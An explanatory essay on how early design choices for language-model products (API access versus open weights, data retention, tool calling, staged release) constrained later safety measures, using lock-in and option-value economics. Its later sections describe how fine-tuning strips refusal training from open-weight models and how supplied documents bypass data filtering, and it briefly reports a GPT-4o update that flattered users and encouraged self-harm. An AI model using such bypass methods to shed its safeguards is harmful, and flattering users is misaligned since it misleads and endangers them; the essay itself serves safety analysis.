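# How early product design choices for language models limited later safety measures

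## What are the parts of a language-model product, and who controls each?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on other computer systems. Between 2019 and 2024, the companies that developed the models decided whether outsiders could download a model or only send requests to it, what form requests would take, which records to keep, and how a model would connect to other programs. Commercial and engineering reasons strongly influenced these design decisions, and worry about misuse influenced some of them. The decisions affected which safety measures were still possible years later, and who could take them.

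### What a language model computes

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model takes a list of tokens and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For a list x₁, …, xₙ, it computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Separate, much simpler code then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the list and runs the model on the longer list. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds.

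Language models learn to predict the next word by practising on existing text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Later models were also trained to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, but the computation stayed the same. An example in *Using the Messages API*, from Anthropic's manual for Claude, shows a single prediction. The request contains a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", supplies the start of the answer up to an open bracket, and limits the output to one token. The input is 42 tokens long, and the output is the letter C. Newer models often produce reasoning before they answer. When Claude Opus 5.5 receives the same question without the supplied opening, its one-letter reply uses 32 output tokens.

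The probabilities depend on the weights, which are numbers set during training. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a file of weights is both information, which anyone with a copy can inspect and pass on, and a tool, which does useful work on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Withholding other parts of the software achieves much less. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the code that generates text from the model. Shevlane noted that determined users could find substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

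Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A company that instead keeps the weights on its own computers and sells or gives access to the model is a provider. Its customers' software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI (2020) described its first API as a "text in, text out" interface.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2019, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it would write reviews to match a given star rating. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can fine-tune them for any purpose. A provider can also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the provider keeps the altered weights. A system prompt is text that the maker of a product places ahead of the conversation, for instance to set the model's role and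 the topics it should avoid. The model receives this text as more tokens, and its weights stay the same.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an online shop builds a support assistant on a provider's model. The shop is the provider's customer. The person typing is a shopper who wants a refund for a missing parcel.

Her message first reaches the shop's software, which assembles a request from the system prompt, the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Requests to Anthropic's API are stateless by default, meaning that the software sends the entire conversation every time and the provider's server does not need to store anything between messages. The shop therefore holds the full record. Only the shop's programmers can change the code at this stage, and they also control its safeguards. They can require a login, limit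 message length, filter text themselves or leave a risky tool off the list. A provider can require these measures but does not operate them. In 2020 OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, and asked who the end users were and how the developer planned to address misuse.

The request then reaches the provider's servers. The provider knows which customer's account sent it and can slow or block that customer's requests. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise kinds of content, check the text. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can decline a request under headings such as "cyber" and "bio", and the customer can arrange for a different Claude model to answer instead. Harmless security or biology work sometimes triggers the classifiers too. Only the provider writes this code, and it can change the code without asking its customers.

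The provider also holds the shopper's data at this point, for a period set by the contract. OpenAI's *Your data* says the company keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can obtain zero data retention, which means the provider stores neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. The two largest American providers disagreed about retention in August 2026, when Anthropic planned to require 30 days for its most capable models and OpenAI kept the zero option, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

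Next, the provider's software joins everything, including the tool descriptions, into one list of tokens for the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the software inserts these descriptions into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. The safeguards at this stage are in the model's weights. Training has made the model likely to refuse certain requests and to rank some instructions above others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out this order of priority as the "Chain of Command". Changing these tendencies means changing the weights, which takes longer than editing a filter, but the provider can do it alone. While the model is generating its answer, classifiers can act again and stop the answer partway, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes.

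In the case of the shopper with the missing parcel, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured message that names a tool, such as "submit_refund", and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The shop's software reads the message and either issues the refund or declines to. It can reject refunds above a certain sum or hold them until an employee approves them. OpenAI advises programmers not to have the model fill in a value the software already has, such as an order number. If the shop's own code supplies the number, a shopper who talks the model into a refund cannot get it applied to someone else's order. The provider sees the tool call and any result the shop reports back, but not the code that runs in between.

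The model's developer, its customers and outside companies each control some of the tools a model uses. Anthropic runs web search and one kind of code execution on its own servers, so it can repair those tools or switch them off. For file editing and operating a desktop computer, Anthropic publishes the tool definitions and has trained its models on them, but the customer's software runs the tools. Outside companies run other tools, which models can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP also connects models to data on those companies' servers, and OpenAI warns its customers that data sent there falls under the companies' own retention policies.

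The shop's software now sends the provider a new request containing the original messages, the tool call and its result. The request goes through the filters and the model again, and the model may produce a reply for the shopper or another tool call. An agent is a model run in this loop so that it takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Agents can work for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

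Whoever runs the loop can limit the number of steps or halt it. In the shop's case the customer runs it, but providers also sell loops that run on their own servers. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) describes an OpenAI interface that keeps track of the conversation and tools by default. Product design therefore partly determines who controls what, and a provider can offer several versions side by side. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers controls everything except any outside tools. The steps are the same, but the company that trained the model receives no requests, holds no data and operates no filter.

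### What is a safety option?

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as refusal training, a filter, monitoring or account suspension. A safety option is a measure that someone could still take later. A filter that runs today is a safeguard, and the power to install a stricter one next month is an option, even if nobody ever uses it. Options matter because developers cannot foresee all the uses of a model. Shevlane adds that the harm a model can do may change after release, as other technologies appear that complement it. Each option depends on control over a particular part of the product:

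| Option | What it involves | What its holder must control |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Taking a model out of use everywhere | Every copy of the weights |
| Patch | Replacing a model, filter or tool with a safer version | The weights or code actually in use |
| Monitor | Looking for signs of harm in present or past use | Access to the requests, or stored records of them |
| Refuse service | Cutting off a user, a customer or a kind of use | A point that requests must pass, and a way to tell users apart |
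| Limit permissions | Narrowing what a model can reach or do through tools | The software that carries out tool calls, or the accounts it uses |

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives a longer list of what a provider can do once a model is in use, from blocking single users and capping the number of prompts to removing the model from the market. In one of its invented cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now run without interruption, and a political group uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except customers on a pre-approved list, such as emergency services. It can do so because the limit is in its own code and the list already exists. O'Brien and colleagues consider such restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source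 models.

Even when a company can withdraw a model, doing so may be difficult. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, when few other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to hesitate more once a model is deeply embedded in their customers' software.

### The choices from 2019 to 2026

- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, publishes a much smaller version and withholds the full weights.
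- November 2019: OpenAI publishes the full weights as the last step of a staged release, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).
- June 2020: OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API and keeps the weights private.
- March 2023: OpenAI stops training on API customers' data by default. Some business customers may ask it to store nothing, under OpenAI's *Data usage policies*.
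- March 2023: OpenAI announces plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services.
- July 2023: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2.
- 2023: OpenAI adds function calling, its name for tool calls, which Coffey and Mital count among its most popular features.
- November 2024: Anthropic introduces MCP.
- 2025: OpenAI releases the Responses API, which stores conversations by default.
- February 2026: NIST launches an initiative on standards for agents, including their security and identity.

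Each case study covers what the company chose, what alternatives existed at the time, what the choice later prevented, and what undoing it took. A technique invented later does not count as an alternative, and a limit does not count as an effect of the choice if it would have arisen anyway, for example because a competitor had already published similar weights. How hard a decision is to undo depends on who else has to act. A provider can rewrite its own filter alone, but changing an interface may force thousands of outside programmers to rewrite their software. This can produce lock-in, where a better alternative exists but each party would lose by switching to it alone.

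## What makes a design choice hard to reverse?

Companies had to design early language-model products before they could see how people would misuse them. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. "By the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

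Collingridge used the term "control cost" for what it takes to correct a mistaken decision. He studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. All took years to build, came in large units, tied up a lot of capital and needed specialised infrastructure, so mistakes were slow and expensive to correct. He advised favouring technologies whose errors come to light quickly and cost little, and keeping several options open. The dilemma is therefore a tendency that designers can weaken. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable.

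Software becomes harder to change once other people have built on it. Economists studied how this happens long before language models existed, and their standard example is the typewriter keyboard.

### How a standard becomes entrenched

In a path-dependent process, events long past, including accidents, have an important influence on the outcome. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the keyboard to illustrate this. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics more or less completed the QWERTY layout. Few people bought the machine, and David estimated that the United States had little more than 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon eliminated typebars, and some had a more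 sensible keyboard. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers then had a reason to buy typewriters with the layout typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Retraining a typist was expensive, while fitting a different keyboard to a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. The hardest part of the system to change was the typists' skill, which no manufacturer controlled. Today, the programs that customers have written to fit a provider's API are similarly hard to change and outside the provider's control.

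Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned this kind of story into a mathematical model, and published a later version in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. An adopter's payoff is the value of the technology to that person, plus a benefit r for everyone who has already chosen it. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are:

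- from A: a + r·n(A)
- from B: b + r·n(B)

Here a is larger than b, and n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters. This person will still choose B if its lead, n(B) − n(A), is greater than (a − b)/r. If the preference for A is worth 2 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, B needs a lead of more than 20. Once B has that lead, both types choose it and the lead only grows. A run of early arrivals who happen to prefer B can therefore cause everyone who arrives later to choose B too. If popularity instead makes a technology less rewarding, for example by driving up the price of its parts, early leads shrink.

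Arthur concluded that when technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, minor early events can decide which one wins, and nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand. He also concluded that the winner may be the worse technology and that small incentives will not dislodge it.

### A worked example of adoption

Suppose that 1,001 companies use the same message format, and each company gains 0.01 from being compatible with each of the other 1,000. Someone then invents a better format, which is worth an extra 3 to anyone who uses it.

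A company that stays with the old format gets 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If it switches alone, it gets the extra 3 but has nobody to exchange messages with, so it ends up 7 worse off. If all the companies switch together, each gets 13. A company with n fellow users gains by switching alone only if 3 is more than 0.01 × n, so beyond 300 fellow users nobody gains by switching alone, though everyone would gain by switching together. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a page of research notes, describes this situation as a Nash equilibrium, which means no one can do better by changing course alone.

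The companies can switch at different times. Once 350 have switched, the next company gets the same value from either format, since 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 for the new one and 0.01 × 650 = 6.5 for the old. After that, each further company does better by switching. Someone could start the process by compensating the first 350 for what they lose at the moment they switch. The first company would need 7 and later ones less and less, for a total of about 1,230, compared with a joint gain of about 3,000. An adapter that translates between the formats might be cheaper still, because a company that switched alone would keep its old contacts.

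The example leaves out the cost of switching. If each company had to spend 4 on rewriting its software, switching together would still leave each one worse off by 1. The companies would then be right to keep the old format, even if engineers thought the new one was much better.

### Was the outcome an avoidable error?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that most supposed cases of lock-in do not involve an avoidable mistake. They began with the QWERTY keyboard. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

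In a second paper, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

| Degree of path dependence | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but they do no harm | Parting one's hair on the left for life |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | Buying the video format that later proves worse |
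| Third | The choice turns out badly, and a better alternative was both known and feasible | Staying with a format when everyone knows that a joint switch would pay |

Only the third describes an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it is rare. In Arthur's numerical example, the first person to adopt technology A gets a payoff of 10 and the first to adopt B gets 4, but B becomes better when many people use it. Arthur concluded that everyone would choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the outcome depends on what people know. If adopters know the payoffs and expect B to become popular, they can choose B from the start. If nobody knows, choosing A is bad luck. It is an avoidable error only if someone knows that B is better and still fails to profit from bringing the adopters together.

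Owners often have a reason to subsidize early adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis imagined two towns that become more attractive to firms as more firms move in. A landowner in the better town can offer the first arrivals cheap leases and recover the money from later ones. With 100 firms and Arthur's payoffs, that landowner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on these offers, while a rival in the worse town could afford only 1,450. Arthur had deliberately excluded such offers by assuming that the technologies were open to all and that nobody could set a price on them.

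The video recorder market made such a correction. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, with cassettes that lasted one hour. RCA brought the rival VHS format to the American market in 1977 with four hours of recording time, enough for a football game. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Sony's format lost despite a two-year lead because buyers cared about recording time and could easily compare it. In a 2009 laboratory study, Hossain and Morgan tested how likely buyers were to stay with an inferior product and found no case of it, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

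This is strong evidence against the claim that markets often get stuck with products that are worse for their buyers. It is much weaker evidence that markets will correct a choice that makes a product unsafe for others. VHS won because its advantage went to the people who paid for it. In the message format example, suppose that the extra 3 went to strangers whom the new format protected from fraud. The companies would then gain nothing by switching, even together, and no landlord or sponsor could recover the cost of persuading them. Such an effect on outsiders, which economists call an externality, can keep an unsafe design in place even without lock-in. When both are present, solving the coordination problem is not enough to change the design.

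### What is it worth to be able to decide later?

Lock-in makes decisions expensive to reverse, but some decisions cannot be reversed at all. In the 1970s, economists worked out how planners should allow for this. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average and choose the plan with the higher total will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. Keeping the forest lets a planner learn more before deciding whether to build the road, an option that is lost once the forest is destroyed. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses the term quasi-option value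 for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In an example with invented figures, the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is safe to publish. Publishing now brings a benefit of 10, followed by another 10 if the model proves safe or a loss of 150 if it does not. Serving the model through an API brings only 6 at first, but the developer can see how people use it before deciding whether to publish.

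| Plan | At first | Later, if safe (90%) | Later, if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −150 | 10 + 9 − 15 = 4 |
| Serve the model and never publish | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Serve the model, then publish only if it proves safe | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6 + 9 = 15 |

A developer who kept the weights private but learned nothing would do best never to publish, and would get 6. Being able to learn before deciding raises this to 15, a gain of 9. This gain is the quasi-option value, which *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes from the net value of waiting. The net value here is 15 − 4 = 11. It is 2 higher than the quasi-option value because serving the model would be slightly better than publishing at once (6 rather than 4) even if the developer learned nothing.

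By waiting, the developer gives up 4 at the start but avoids a one-in-ten chance of the loss. Publishing at once is therefore better only if the loss is below 40. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule that investors should commit to an investment that cannot be undone only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In this example, the two are equal, at 4 each, when the loss is 40.

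The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Restricted access teaches as much as open access.** Outside researchers who have the weights can run tests that an API does not allow. Suppose that serving the model would reveal a danger only half the time. Serving first, and publishing if nothing went wrong, would then be worth 7.5 instead of 15. If the chance of detection were below 40%, a clean record would not justify publishing at all, and the option to learn would be worth nothing.
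- **No competitor publishes a similar model.** If a competitor's model would cause the same loss anyway, the developer gives up 4 by waiting and prevents nothing. With these figures, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of this is above about 73%.
- **The developer counts the whole loss.** A company that expects to bear only a quarter of the 150 faces a loss of 37.5. This is below 40, so it would publish at once, even though waiting would be better for society.
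- **Delay does not reduce the later benefit.** *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that waiting often uses up some of the benefit and can mean missing the best moment to act.

The example shows which facts matter in deciding whether to publish weights. It doesn't settle whether publishing them is right in general, because real developers disagree about every one of these numbers.

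### How to grade and test a decision

The forum post also treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Three grades are enough to compare language-model companies' decisions. A choice is **reversible** if the company can undo it quickly and on its own. It is **hard to reverse** if others have to change something or pay. It is **irreversible** if no one can undo it, such as when strangers have copies of a model's weights.

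How hard a choice is to reverse can change over time. In 1880, when few people owned a typewriter, Remington could probably have changed its keyboard easily. Twenty years later, it would have needed the cooperation of typists and typing schools across the country. The difficulty also depends on which part of a decision someone wants to undo. A company can stop publishing new model weights at any time, but it can't recall the ones it has already released.

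Five questions help to place a decision in one of these grades. The table answers them for the keyboard, the forest near Paris, and the hourly prompt limit in O'Brien and colleagues' invented case, which a company raised and then had to bring back:

| Question | Prompt limit | Keyboard layout around 1900 | Forest felled for a motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who still holds the thing? | The company, in its own code | Manufacturers hold the designs, typists the skill | Nobody |
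| Who else must act? | Nobody | Typists, schools and employers | No one is able to |
| What does it cost? | Some service to heavy users | Retraining, and slower work in the meantime | No sum restores the old forest |
| How long does it take? | About as long as changing a setting | Probably years | Generations, even for a new wood to grow |
| What remains afterwards? | Any harm the agents have already done | Old machines and old habits | The loss of the original forest |

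The last question matters even for decisions that are easy to undo. A company can turn on record-keeping in a day, but it will have no records from before then.

A decision can also be hard to reverse without being the reason a safety measure is missing. One causal test is whether a workable alternative was known when the company decided, and whether that alternative would have survived competition. If nobody knew of one, the decision was at worst bad luck, which is the second degree in Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme. They also required that an alternative's benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of administering it. They accepted that an error may have been avoidable in the past even if no remedy exists today, so the test applies to the time of the decision.

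Competition is harder to judge. Collingridge thought it narrows the range of options, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. A company that adopted a safer but less convenient design might have lost its customers to a competitor, and the unsafe design would have spread anyway. In that case competitive pressure caused the limit, and a rule that applied to every company might have prevented it. The best evidence that an alternative could have survived is a company that used it at the time and kept its customers. If no company did, the question often stays open, because perhaps none tried.

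## What can a developer still do after publishing a model's weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of every copy that other people download, but it still decides what to publish next. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, then kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020.

### How developers released models from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but argued that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. The company called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a blog post published the day after the announcement that made a case for release,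 noted this uncertainty.

OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights in February 2019, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. At each stage it could look for harm and stop publishing larger versions if it found any. This followed the plan in the option-value example, in which a developer learns first and publishes afterwards. The weakness was that people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not watch them, so it had to search for public discussion of misuse and for code or instructions that misusers had written. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

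OpenAI got better information from its research partners. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. So OpenAI knew by November that misuse was possible, though it had not seen any significant misuse.

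The delay influenced other developers. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion weights, but nobody had published a language model of GPT-2's full size. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also adopted staged release. But by November, other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI completed its own release.

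In 2020 OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 only through an API. Selling access would pay for its research. Few organisations could run such large models anyway. And OpenAI could respond to misuse through an API, but could not adjust access to a model it had published. Only the third reason concerns safety, and the first two alone might well have led a company to make the same choice.

Shevlane made a general safety argument for what he called structured access. He distinguished use controls, which govern who may use a model and for what, from modification controls, which stop users from altering the model or building their own version. For example, a developer might refuse access to anyone who wants to use its model for medical diagnosis, but that rule doesn't work if the people it excludes can get a copy elsewhere. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses its modification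 controls, and its use controls affect only people who choose to obey them. Shevlane also warned against sharing weights with a select group, because the recipients may pass them on.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights online, and they spread through file-sharing networks. In 2022, Stability AI had planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). In July 2023, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

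Since then, open-weight models have come much closer to the best private ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons before it answers, in January 2025. OpenAI followed in August with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion weights, almost 2,000 times as many as GPT-2. Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in its own apps and API in October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

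### Which safeguards survive publication?

Suppose a developer learns, a week after release, that its open-weight model gives working help with some serious crime. The developer could tighten a filter, search its records, suspend accounts, change the model or withdraw it. These measures differ in how well they work on copies that other people hold.

A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but because the filter runs outside the model, whoever runs the model can leave it out. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, still considers such filters worthwhile in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. They guard against accidents and against users with little skill, and companies can build them into products.

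A developer can't monitor its model when others run it, because it doesn't receive the requests. Hosting companies may be able to do so instead, since they see the requests and can look for signs of harm. A model as large as K3.1 Pro needs a great deal of specialised hardware, so most people will probably use it on a host's servers, including Moonshot's own. But a criminal can choose the host that monitors least carefully, and an organisation with enough money can run the model itself.

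Suspending an account doesn't stop a banned user from downloading the model and running it. The closest substitute is a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) judged in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, that developers have limited means to enforce such terms. They cited allegations that people had used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

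A developer can still release patches, but they reach only the people who want them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and because the model ran on its servers, the change reached everybody. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss, whose weights are public. It could publish a corrected version, and businesses worried about the fault would probably switch, but anyone who liked the fault would keep the old file.

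A developer cannot recall published weights but can slow their spread. The larger gpt-oss model has been downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If OpenAI took down the official file, those copies would still work and their owners could share them. The UK AI Security Institute still recommends halting downloads when a developer finds a serious danger, because fewer people then get the model. Halting downloads should help most in the first hours after release, and with models so large that few people have stored a copy.

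Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with every download. An unaltered copy will refuse the same requests as the model on the developer's own servers. But fine-tuning can remove the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples defeat current defences of this kind within minutes. People then share the altered models. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of open-weight language models that others had fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of such models derive from gpt-oss. Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose and don't test its behaviour afterwards.

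These counts measure how available altered models are, but they provide little evidence of how many people use them to do harm. The evidence of harm is stronger for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### Can a developer keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights?

Refusal training is easy to undo because it mostly changes how a model responds, and leaves what it knows in place. A developer can try instead to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all, by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this holds up when an attacker has the weights. (The first author is Kyle O'Brien, who is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.)

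Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but different training data. To remove knowledge related to biological weapons, the researchers filtered the data in two steps. First, a program searched every document for words from a list of technical terms and kept those with fewer than two of the terms, which were more than 90% of the documents. Second, a small classifier judged whether each remaining document was about the dangerous subject or ordinary biology.

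The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

The researchers used harmless questions about related biology to measure what the models had learned. Someone who knew no biology could get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right by always picking the longest of the four answers. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a format in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on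 other subjects.

To attack the filtered models, the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over 10,000 training steps. The models still resisted. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models.

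However, a filtered model can still use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a research abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence survived an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the abstracts. A developer that publishes the weights gives up a provider's ability to decide which documents the model may consult for which users. The researchers add that a person who can find the right paper may not need much help from a model.

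They also tried to teach the models false information about the subject by mixing invented documents into the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and in some tests it left the models with more knowledge of the subject.

It is uncertain how far the good results extend to the largest models. The tested model, with 6.9 billion weights, is small by current standards, and the tests covered factual knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon. The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so a serious attacker could use much more computing power. Casper and colleagues concluded from several studies that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. They cite one test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering for hacking remains an open question,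 because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

A developer also has to filter the data before training the model, so one of the most durable safeguards for an open-weight model depends on an early choice. The developer may discover that its filter missed something only after a long and expensive training run, and may then have to start again.

### What did Moonshot remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro?

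Moonshot said that it had left material related to cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. It tested the effect by training a second version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the scores on Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

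| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This was enough by Moonshot's own standard, because it put K3.1 Pro nearly 5 points behind DeepSeek's model instead of nearly 5 points ahead. But that standard is modest, since the released model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as K3, which Moonshot had published three months earlier.

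Moonshot's method probably differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training. The cuts therefore probably affected only that later training, and whatever K3 had already learned about attacking computers would still be in the weights. If so, we can infer little about K3.1 Pro from the resistance that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues measured, and someone with the right examples and enough hardware might recover much of the difference. Outsiders need the weights to check the released model's score, and they would also need the version trained without the cuts to check the 90.5%.

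### Testing the model that an attacker would make

Ordinary safety tests measure how a model behaves as its developer ships it. They underestimate the danger of an open-weight model, because an attacker will alter it first. The developer can therefore fine-tune its own model to be as dangerous as possible, measure the result, and use it to decide whether to publish. The UK AI Security Institute ranks filtering the training data and running such tests with full access to the weights as the two most important measures for open-weight models.

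In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use, and published it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta gave no public assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework when it published the model in 2025.

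The result of a worst-case test depends heavily on how skilfully the testers alter the model, and researchers have not agreed on a standard procedure. Most published tests use only fine-tuning, which is one of several ways to alter a model. Testers also run the test once, while attackers can keep trying better methods for as long as they have the file. A reassuring result therefore covers only the danger at the time of release, and the developer can't act on any danger that emerges later.

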